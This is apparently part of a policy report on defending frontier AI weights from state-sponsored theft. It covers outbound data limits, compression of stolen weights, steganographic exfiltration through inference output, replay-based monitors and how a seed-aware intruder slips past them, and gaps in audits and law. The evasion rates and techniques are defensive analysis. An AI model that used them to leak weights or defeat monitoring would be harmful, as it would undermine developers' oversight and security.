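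RAND doesn't explain why some experts thought SL3 sufficient, but the cases described earlier give that view some support. The state groups in those cases relied heavily on stolen credentials, unmonitored appliances and alerts that nobody followed up, and SL3 deals with much of this. However, those intrusions were all discovered, and an OC5 operation may look quite different.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Brundage makes a more detailed case that defence is possible. Like RAND, he starts from the size of the files and the small number of people who need to read them. He then compares weights with the root keys that underpin secure websites. Billions of people depend on these keys, yet their owners routinely keep them safe inside special devices. He also cites nuclear weapons, which their owners keep ready for use and have still protected from theft. He aims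 to make stealing a model much more expensive than building one, and doesn't expect security to be perfect.

Brundage also sets out the pessimists' case. An attacker has many possible routes and needs only one to work. AI systems depend on large amounts of software and hardware from many suppliers, and some employees may be spies or under threat. He cites Stuxnet, the program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, at a reported cost of about $1 billion. Iran had taken serious precautions, but press reports in RAND's references describe a secret agent and hacked suppliers as ways in, which better passwords would not stop.

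Root keys are an imperfect comparison because they are easier to guard. A root key is tiny and performs one simple operation, often rarely, so a small device can protect it. Thousands of processors use a model's weights all day, and engineers keep changing the software that runs them. The device proposed for SL5 would have to do far more than one that holds a key, which gives an attacker more opportunities. The comparison with nuclear weapons has a similar limitation, since they are stored until needed, while weights are used constantly to serve customers.

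Pessimists can also object to written security levels in general. A company may enforce every rule perfectly and still have the wrong rules. It may also find real isolation too inconvenient, adopt a weaker substitute and still call it SL5. This seems a serious risk, because a developer can see the burden of a measure immediately but may never learn which thefts it prevented.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that one could "plausibly" claim would stop most top-priority operations. Some people take SL5 to mean that such an operation would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. Critics think even 80 per cent is unachievable for a file in constant use. Even if a system met that figure, and three states each made an independent attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 49 per cent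 chance that at least one would succeed.

But the weights may not need protection for the full two years, because a model may lose much of its strategic value within a year. If the same 20 per cent risk is spread evenly over the two years, it is about 11 per cent in a single year. A developer could reasonably pursue strong protection for its newest weights without believing it can keep every model safe indefinitely.

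The evidence can't settle the dispute, because few OC5 operations become public and no developer had an SL5 system for such operations to target. The pessimists have a strong case that no defence can guarantee security, but a weaker case against trying, since even an imperfect defence can force a state to spend more, take longer and risk being caught.

### A national effort to reach SL5

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later proposal by the study's lead author, Nevo, calls for the White House to close the gap by coordinating research on hardware, software, staff screening and secure buildings over the next few years. The government would first fund small pilot centres that run models but don't train them from scratch. It would then spend tens of billions of dollars on full-scale centres, which it would build with private partners and own.

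Nevo thinks companies won't do this alone because they bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind its rivals. He wants the tools for SL5 to exist in case a model becomes important enough to need them, but he doesn't ask developers to adopt SL5 immediately. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has a similar aim and concentrates on buildings, equipment and skills that take years to prepare.

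Ordinary government secrecy may not suit AI companies, however. Thiergart (2025) co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, she says that AI companies employ many foreign citizens in jobs that others can't easily fill, that American security clearances take too long, and that dividing information among small groups would slow research. She adds that few leading engineers would move to a remote desert site to work beside the computers. She leaves open whether a developer could keep running a model for users at SL5.

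A voluntary scheme would probably not be enough. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways for government and industry to improve security. It rates legally enforced standards as the most likely to protect against states, but also the most burdensome. Voluntary schemes may need weaker requirements, because strict ones could discourage companies from joining.

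The part of Nevo's plan most relevant to monitoring is a quarterly attack exercise led by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA. They would use undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' credentials, which would imitate a foreign service much better than a commercial red team can. If the developer failed the exercise, it would learn what its monitoring had missed, but a pass would be harder to interpret, because even an excellent team working for three months can do far less than a state operation with 1,000 people working for years.

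## Limits on how much data can leave the network

An outbound limit works even when nobody has noticed the intruder. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, explains that if only 10 gigabytes (GB) can leave a data centre, a thief can't steal more than 10 GB of anything. Because weights are so large, a low limit can stretch a theft from hours to years, which gives monitoring time to detect it. But thieves can shrink the weights before sending them, and a company that serves customers has to let a lot of data out.

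### How long a copy takes

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 GB. RAND's example of a limit for SL3, the middle of its five security levels, is 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying all the weights out of the network would take 1.25 million hours, or about 143 years.

Limits on individual accounts can add up to more than a full copy of the weights. If 50 accounts can each take out 1 GB a month, together they can take out 600 GB a year. The whole model is 500 GB, and RAND's ceiling is 1 per cent of the weights, or 5 GB. An intruder would need all 50 accounts to take that much, but CISA's red teams several times took over the systems that control every account on a network. A developer therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each account, enforced by equipment that doesn't depend on the company's main login system.

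RAND's SL5 limit of 50 GB a month adds up to 600 GB a year. A limit that high can't protect the weights by itself, so SL5 relies on people reviewing each transfer. Reviewers couldn't read 50 GB of data, but they could refuse any file whose contents they can't identify.

A limit on outgoing data is useful if stealing the weights would take longer than the developer needs to find the intruder. The BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted an average of 393 days. To stop an intruder from copying out 500 GB of weights in that time, the limit would have to be below about 1.3 GB a day.

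### How far thieves can shrink the weights

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a useful copy of a model could be. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but those versions have to work quickly. A thief can accept a copy that must be unpacked and trained a little more before it works.

The researchers split the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the nearest match from a list of patterns, so they stored little more than the pattern's number for each group. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After unpacking the weights, they repaired the damage with further training. They tested two small models from the Qwen2 family on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

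| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| 7 billion weights | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when the researchers compressed it 14-fold. The larger one lost 22 points at 11-fold, but they used only 50 million tokens (word fragments) of text to repair it, compared with a billion for the smaller model. A state could afford far more repair than either model received.

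Even so, these results fall short of the paper's headline claim of 16-fold to 100-fold compression with only small trade-offs. The researchers achieved their highest compression on Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, which they compressed 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. The average error in the weights was very small, but the researchers didn't run full tests of the compressed model, so the result doesn't show whether it could still answer questions.

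The next table applies these ratios to the trillion-weight model, on the cautious assumption that they would work for it.

| Bits per weight | Size of copy | Time at 400 kilobytes an hour | Time at 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 570 years | 40 months |
| 4 | 500 GB | 143 years | 10 months |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 41 years | 3 months |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 3.6 years | 8 days |

Even with the most extreme compression, an attacker would need more than three years to steal a copy under the lower limit, but only days under the higher one. The 1 per cent ceiling also gives less protection than it seems to, because 5 GB is 40 per cent of the smallest copy. A developer should base its limit on the smallest copy that might still work, and expect that size to fall as compression improves.

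Compression gives defenders another chance to notice the theft, because the thief has to compress the weights on the victim's computers before sending them. Brown and colleagues think this activity could be detectable, although a thief might hide it by compressing the weights piece by piece.

The researchers also tested ways to alter the weights before any theft. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Another defence regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers could undo this for a single layer with standard mathematics, but found it much harder to recover a whole model.

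They preferred a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where the developer was using that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived some further training, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. The mark can't stop a theft, and it helps afterwards only if the developer gets hold of the stolen weights, which an intelligence service would have good reason to keep secret.

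### Why customers break a simple limit

A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, so a provider that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out about 4 terabytes. The 500 GB copy would equal three hours of that traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual traffic lower, at hundreds of gigabytes a day, but even that is enough for a full copy within days. A limit low enough to prevent the theft would therefore also block the traffic the provider needs to serve its users.

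If the developer inspects its traffic, an intruder can't send the weights openly and has to hide them in answers that look normal, a practice called steganography. For example, an intruder who controls the server could let the choice between two equally suitable words stand for a 0 or a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer would collect the answers. Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days such a theft would take as

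T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the number of bits each customer receives a day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the developer has a chance p of catching the thief each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

In one example, the model has 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each. The thief controls 200,000 accounts, can use a tenth of the output and faces a 0.1 per cent daily chance of discovery.

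| What the average customer receives each day | Time without compression | Chance of success | Time with 32-fold compression | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 4 days | 99.6% |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 99% | 4 hours | Over 99.9% |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | Over 99.9% | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% |

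Offering customers images, speech or video can help the thief even more than compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that assemble the final output. The developer could then base the language model's limit on text alone.

The results also show that better monitoring is most worth paying for when a theft would be slow. If the daily chance of discovery were 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, theft of the compressed weights through the text service would succeed only 15 per cent of the time, down from 83 per cent. Theft of the compressed weights through the service with images would still succeed 96 per cent of the time, because it would take only four days.

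Several of the assumptions favour the thief. The researchers chose 200,000 as the largest number of accounts that might escape notice; with only 20,000 accounts, every theft would take ten times as long. Their smaller test model had already lost eight points at slightly less than 32-fold compression. They also assume that the daily chance of discovery stays the same however much the thief sends, which makes fast thefts look safer than they probably are.

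A developer can lower the limit by compressing its answers, because text generally compresses much better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes having the most capable model answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full response. Compression alone wouldn't be enough for a very large service. If it shrank 4 terabytes of daily traffic tenfold, to 400 GB, an attacker could still copy all the weights in 30 hours.

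The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about limiting how much data can leave systems with access to the weights. Some considered the limits extremely useful and thought a developer could impose them without much effect on legitimate work. Others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Each side is right about some systems, and the experts may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind. A few kilobytes an hour may be plenty for a researcher who needs a table of test results, but the limit for a popular video service would have to be so high that it would hardly slow a thief.

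### Checking answers by replaying them

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking a model's answers for hidden data. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the choice. The server that passes answers to customers would log every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server would replay a random sample. If an intruder has changed some of the words in an answer to carry data, the replayed answer will differ from the logged one.

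Checking answers this way takes much less computation than running the model twice, because the trusted server can check a finished answer in a single pass instead of writing it again word by word. The server also doesn't have to check every answer. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

However, a replay can differ from the original output even when nobody has tampered with it. Processors round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they are handling, and when two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one the model picks. This affected about 2 per cent of tokens in the experiments, so the researchers estimate how likely each mismatch is to come from rounding. They then calculate how much data a thief could hide in mismatches that look like rounding. The thief can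 hide nothing where only one token is acceptable, and one bit where two are.

Tests of the method used 500 prompts from real users on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. The estimate for the largest model was that a thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic to carry stolen weights, which would make the theft at least 200 times slower. For example, stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1 terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

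For the trillion-weight model with 4 terabytes of daily traffic, 0.5 per cent is 20 GB a day. The 500 GB copy would take 25 days to send out instead of three hours, but a 144 GB copy would take only about a week. Verification therefore works best with a limit on total traffic.

The false-alarm rate is less clear. It is below 1 per cent in the paper's summary but 0.01 per cent in its list of results. If the rate applies to each token, a legitimate answer of 500 tokens would raise about five false alarms at 1 per cent, while about one such answer in 20 would raise one at 0.01 per cent. Either rate would overwhelm analysts who investigated every flagged token. Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how to combine the flags.

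A follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), tested the simplest alarm rule, which raises an alarm at the first token the earlier method classes as dangerous. Across four models, the rule missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, yet it raised alarms on nearly all honest traffic. It missed the attacks because the intruder used only tokens that the model ranked highly, which the method classes as merely suspicious. The false alarms occurred because rounding errors in honest traffic occasionally produced a mismatch at an unlikely token, which the method classes as dangerous.

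Their replacement keeps a running score that starts at 1 and changes after each answer. It multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that is hard to explain by rounding and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. If q is 5 per cent and λ is 10, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 10.5, and any other answer halves it. On honest traffic these changes cancel out on average, so the score seldom grows large. The monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs.

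The new monitor caught every attack by an intruder without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knew the seed could make detection harder by changing a word only where another was nearly tied with it. On one model, the monitor never caught this intruder within the test's 250 answers, even when the intruder leaked up to 0.03 bits per token. If the intruder could sustain the highest rate across a trillion tokens a day, about 3.8 GB would leave the network each day, and the 500 GB copy would take just over four months. A longer test might have caught some of these attacks, but not any that kept their mismatches within the honest rate.

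The guarantee on false alarms also holds only while customers' prompts, the model and the software stay similar to those used for calibration. A company would have to recalibrate the monitor whenever it updated its software. The approach depends on complete logs, secret sampling and a verification server that the intruder doesn't control. A thief who copied a disk through a storage controller would bypass the monitor.

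Replaying answers can't detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers, because those answers are genuine. A distilled model copies some of the original's abilities without its weights, though Brown and colleagues note that it usually performs much worse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also cites research in which outsiders recovered approximate weights or details of a model's architecture through ordinary access, and suggests that refusals might make a model's dangerous abilities harder to copy. A company can look for accounts that ask unusually many systematic questions and limit how much each account receives, but a patient buyer could spread the questions over many accounts. An outbound limit on the whole service would do little, because it would have to let through the answers customers pay for.

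### An isolated network with a physical limit

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first draft appeared in March 2026, avoids much of the conflict with customers by focusing on models that a company uses internally. Its main example is a developer that is close to automating its own AI research, and whose best model may be worth more for that research than on sale. The model would run on a network with no outside connections. The network could include several sites, joined by links that each pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device wouldn't expose the traffic.

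Inside this network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only approved software. Hardware would limit how much data could leave each enclave, and the limit would hold "even if attempts go undetected". To stay within the limit, the company could move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or remove the model's written reasoning and send out only its conclusions. The model could also send out a short experiment plan for a weaker model outside the enclave to carry out. The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the necessary output, and calls for other controls if they aren't.

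It leaves open how low the limit should be. The choice is hard because weights can be compressed. Keeping even a 12.5 GB copy from leaving within 393 days would require a limit of about 32 MB a day. That is roughly 6 million words, about as much as 50 people could read in a working day. It might be enough for a research team, but thousands of AI agents exchanging work across the boundary would soon use it up.

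The standard could make it much harder to train one model at several sites. Each enclave has to be in a single facility and can't have a direct network connection to another, so any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Sites that train a model together normally exchange updates to its weights throughout training. The draft says this kind of training may prove infeasible and offers one speculative alternative, exchanging updates by courier once a day. For a trillion 16-bit weights, a full set of updates would be about 2 terabytes, which fits on a single drive, but the sites would have to wait for each delivery and guard every drive. The SL5 Task Force is asking whether anyone can secure long-distance connections well enough to make couriers unnecessary.

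The draft's main open question about detection is how to find malicious material in incoming data. Training data or documents from outside could contain material designed to sabotage a model or make it follow an intruder's instructions, and no existing method reliably finds it. The draft requires companies to hold outside data in a separate area for automated checks and human review, and to invest in better detection. For outgoing data, it recommends watching for steganography and unusual traffic, but treats the physical limit as the safeguard if this monitoring fails.

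### Keeping the weights encrypted in use

In the research on compression and replayed answers, the intruder already controls a server that can read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent an intruder from gaining that access. The weights stay encrypted in storage and in transit, and a protected part of the processor decrypts them only while it uses them. The processor can also prove which software it is running, so the owner can withhold the key from a machine that someone has tampered with. An intruder with administrator access could still copy the disk, as the BRICKSTORM intruders copied servers, but would get only encrypted data.

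The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as a next step, though they disagreed about much else. They thought it was feasible in the near term, although it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes gaps that remained in 2026. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to help protect their memory and check their software, and commercial products generally don't claim to resist physical attack.

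An intruder might also combine approved operations to send out data in a way nobody approved. One possible answer is a chip that accepts operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Another is to bundle operations into larger units and check each bundle for leaks. Even then, approved software with an undiscovered flaw could release decrypted weights, so the developer would still need an outbound limit. The task force advises companies to approach chip makers while they are still designing new chips, because these features take years to develop and nobody can add them to finished hardware.

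## How security monitoring is audited and what the law asks of AI developers

Customers and governments can't see whether a developer logs every read of its weights or limits what leaves its network, so they have to rely on the developer's word or on an auditor. Most audits check that security measures exist and that staff follow them. Only a few test whether those measures would catch a capable intruder. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish how they protect their weights, and Illinois will also require an independent audit from 2028. None of these laws sets a minimum standard of protection against state-level intrusion.

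### Three questions an auditor can ask

Suppose a developer has a rule that raises an alert whenever somebody creates an administrator account. An auditor can check that the rule exists by looking at the settings, which takes minutes. To find out whether it worked over the past six months, the auditor could pick some of the administrator accounts that staff created in that time and check that each one produced an alert that somebody read. Testing whether the rule would catch a capable intruder requires a red team to create an administrator account without warning the analysts.

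An organisation can have the right alert rules and logs and still fail to detect an intrusion. At one organisation that CISA tested, a suitable alert existed but was switched off, so an auditor who read only the list of rules would have found nothing wrong. GAO's audit of federal logging checked only whether agencies kept the required records.

Many technology companies have a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses their controls. "SOC" here does not mean security operations centre. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. FedRAMP is the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, and its High level is for systems whose compromise could do severe harm. CMMC is the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme for its contractors,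 and Level 3, the highest, is meant to protect information that state-level intruders want.

Financial regulators in Europe use threat-led tests, in which a red team imitates the hacking groups most likely to attack a particular bank. The British scheme is CBEST, and TIBER-EU is the equivalent from the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by regulators to undergo such tests, normally every three years.

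| Regime | Who chooses the scope | What the assessors examine | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | The company | Descriptions and settings of controls on one date | Customers can read the report, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
| SOC 2 Type II | The company | Samples of records from a period, usually 3 to 12 months | As for Type I |
| ISO 27001 | The company | Policies, risk assessments, interviews and sampled records, with yearly follow-ups | The certificate, which states the scope |
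| FedRAMP High | The cloud provider draws the boundary and the government reviews it | Tests of the controls, repeated in part each year, and monthly vulnerability scans | A public listing; agencies can read the full file |
| CMMC Level 3 | The contractor, under Pentagon rules on which systems count | Documents, interviews and tests by Pentagon assessors every three years | No public report |
| CBEST | The firm and its regulators | A simulated attack on live systems | Combined findings without firms' names |
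| TIBER-EU and DORA | The firm, with the regulator's approval | A simulated attack on live systems, lasting at least 12 weeks | Generally nothing about individual firms |

A developer that chooses the scope of its own audit could get a clean SOC 2 Type II report on the service it sells while leaving out its training cluster. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) to confirm that the scope includes training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. A customer can check this by reading the report's system description.

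CMMC Level 3 has the most specific requirements for the people who do the monitoring. The contractor must have a 24-hour security operations centre, though some staff may be on call, and must actively search for intruders as well as wait for alerts. FedRAMP High and CMMC Level 3 both include attack tests, but most of their requirements concern controls that an assessor can check against records.

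### What tests of British financial firms found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* combines the findings of 13 tests at banks, insurers, asset managers and companies that run financial infrastructure. Regulators require certain firms to take part, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. Threat intelligence specialists decide which attacks would be both plausible and severe for each firm's most important services. In 2025, the attackers red teams most often imitated included highly capable state groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders.

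The red teams found serious gaps in detection. Some firms had poorly tuned monitoring or alerts, including endpoint sensors and detection of data leaving the network, which made them less able to notice an attack early. Other firms did not inspect their traffic properly, which let the testers hide among legitimate connections or open outside connections from unmonitored devices. The Bank of England counted 469 successful tactics in total, about 36 per test.

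The BRICKSTORM intruders also used unmonitored devices. Red teams found the same gap at financial firms, which is worrying because regulators supervise these firms closely and the firms know they may be tested.

The firms had also rated their own work on threat intelligence, and their scores exceeded their targets in every category. Most gave themselves the highest marks for day-to-day operations, which include detecting and analysing threats. These ratings don't directly contradict the red teams' findings, since a firm can study hacking groups well and still fail to notice an intrusion by one. But an auditor who relied on the questionnaires would have thought better of the firms' security than the red teams did.

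The findings can't provide a detection rate because the Bank of England does not report how many of the 13 firms had each weakness or how long the testers went unnoticed. The Bank does urge firms to hire a different testing company each time and to confirm that each repair reduces the risk. Both practices would help an AI developer whose defenders have grown used to one red team.

Before 2023, only the participating firms received CBEST results, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). Publishing combined findings lets other firms learn from common mistakes without revealing to intruders which bank made them. This would work less well for AI because there are so few frontier developers. If only four took part in a round, a reader with a little inside knowledge could probably guess which one had an unmonitored backup server.

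### An audit of one claim about weights

A developer might claim that "all access to weights is logged and reviewed". The audit below would test that claim in four stages. Its numbers are invented, except those taken from earlier examples.

The auditor first checks that the developer has listed every copy of the model, because a log can't cover a copy that nobody has listed. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to obtain a complete inventory of models and compare it with logs from training jobs, model storage and deployment systems. If the developer lists 40 copies but storage records show 43, the other three might be an old backup, a researcher's test copy and a cloned disk. Any claim that all copies are monitored is then in doubt, however good the logs for the 40 listed copies are.

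Next, the auditor needs a sample of accesses from a record independent of the access log, such as traffic from the storage system or the hypervisor's list of cloned disks. A sample taken from the log would contain only logged accesses, so logging would look complete even if half of all accesses were missing.

On systems with 1,000 sessions a day, 90 days of records contain 90,000 sessions. Suppose the auditor picks 300 at random and finds a log entry for every one. If 1 per cent of sessions were missing from the log, the chance of this result would be

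0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the auditor can be fairly confident that less than 1 per cent are missing. That would satisfy most auditors, but 1 per cent of 90,000 is 900 sessions, and a thief may need only one. Software could compare all 90,000 sessions with the log, which would leave the auditor free to examine the reviews.

An auditor should be able to trace each log entry to a reviewer other than the person who read the weights, and to the time and decision of the review. A reviewer who approved 1,000 entries in ten minutes spent 0.6 seconds on each, on average. Spending five minutes on each would take 83 hours, so a developer that has 1,000 sessions a day and says it reviews every one probably means that software reviews them all and people look at the unusual ones. That may be good monitoring, but the developer should describe it accurately, and the auditor should then examine how the software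 decides which sessions are unusual.

Finally, the auditor runs an unannounced test. With the agreement of a few trusted agents, a tester uses an account whose routine use doesn't require reading the weights and starts copying them to another machine inside the developer's network, so that they never leave it. The auditor records when the log entry appears, an alert follows, an analyst opens the alert, and the copying stops.

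At 1 gigabit a second, a 500 GB copy of the trillion-weight model would take 67 minutes. Even if an analyst stopped the transfer after 20 minutes, 150 GB would already have been copied, slightly more than the 144 GB that a compressed copy might need. The auditor should repeat the test through a backup and a disk copy, which the access log may not record.

### What the American state laws require

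California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each must publish a framework covering ten matters, including how it uses cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties".

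"External parties" must include foreign intelligence services, but the law doesn't name them or specify how much protection the weights need. The clause doesn't mention logging or monitoring either. The law also doesn't define "unreleased". A company that sells access to a model has released the model but not its weights, so the clause ought to cover those weights, though a developer could argue that it covers only models still in development.

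The developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. These requirements give published promises some legal force, but they also give developers a reason to promise little. For example, a promise of "appropriate safeguards" would be very hard to break, whereas a regulator could check a promise to log every read of the weights.

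New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 became law in July 2026 and closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The clause on weights in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is identical to California's.

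Both California and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but a theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an intelligence service quietly used a stolen model for research and injured nobody, a developer that discovered the theft would have no duty to report it under this part of either law. For a theft that does qualify, California gives developers 15 days from discovery, and Illinois gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe it happened. Developers have 24 hours to notify the authorities of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

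Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. From 1 January 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee papers. The final law left out the audit requirement.

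The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law that includes the framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. If the developer promised in its framework that staff log and review all access to the weights, the auditor would have to consider whether they do. But the law doesn't require an unannounced test. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety, but the law doesn't specifically require anyone who knows how to detect an intruder. A developer with good records could therefore pass the audit even if its security operations centre would miss a theft.

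Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company covered, with annual revenue of $500 million, these maximums are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of revenue, and publicity from a bad audit may well cost it more.

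### The European code and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can show they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the rules.

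Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) agree to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". Under the Code, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, so the standard should rise as defences improve. The chapter covers monitoring more directly than the state laws do. It lists endpoint sensors or similar detection tools on company networks and devices, and a security team to handle the alerts. It treats the theft of weights as a serious breach, which signatories should report within five days of learning about it.

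The Code asks each developer to name the attackers that its security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. States are covered only as "other" attackers that the developer expects. After the campaigns by GTG-1002 and Vapor Panda, a frontier developer would struggle to argue that it expects no state attackers, but whether to list them is still largely its own decision.

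President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board.

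The accord's wording on hacking concerns the companies' own models. Each company is to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of the four layers mentions stolen weights or foreign intruders. The outside auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which could include testing how well the company detects thieves, if the company wants that. The accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and they could adopt threat-led tests at those meetings without waiting for a law.

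| Text | What it asks about the security of weights | Independent audit | State intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | State-of-the-art measures against attackers that the developer names | No general yearly audit | Included if the developer expects them |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow practices to protect unreleased weights | None | Covered by "external parties", but not named |
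| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | None | Similar to California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same clause as California | Every year from 2028 | Covered by "external parties", but not named |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Nothing specific | Yes, with no common method | Not mentioned |

### Paperwork, secrets and trust

Critics can fairly say that audits reward paperwork. Under the first item in the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines, auditors confirm that policies on auditing exist, have a senior person's approval and have been reviewed recently. A company could meet these requirements without improving any detection rules, and writing the policies might take up time that staff could have spent fixing some. Poor grades can also mislead, as when the State Department received a zero for logging after it had caught Storm-0558.

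The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a shift from documents to proof that a company's processes "are actually operating as intended". That would be an improvement, because it would expose a developer that had written a good policy and ignored it. But a process can operate as intended and still miss an intruder, which was presumably true of many of the banks' processes before red teams tested them.

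Audits also create secrets worth stealing. An auditor's notes might list the machines without sensors, the hours when nobody is on duty and the alerts that staff ignore, information that would otherwise take a careful intruder months to gather. An auditing firm with several AI developers as clients would be an attractive target. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises without copying documents or taking notes. These restrictions make sense, but they make it harder for an auditor to recheck a doubtful record later or show it to someone else.

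The law also lets developers redact the published report to protect their cybersecurity, and state officials receive a redacted version too. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as security allows. Even so, an official may not be able to tell whether a redaction removed a dangerous detail or one that would embarrass the developer.

Audits are useful because untested claims are often wrong, even when the people who make them are honest. The organisation whose alert was switched off probably believed it was on. Companies can also be slow to correct a claim they know to be doubtful, as Microsoft was with its explanation of the stolen key. A developer's claim about its own monitoring deserves no more trust than these did until someone independent has tested it.

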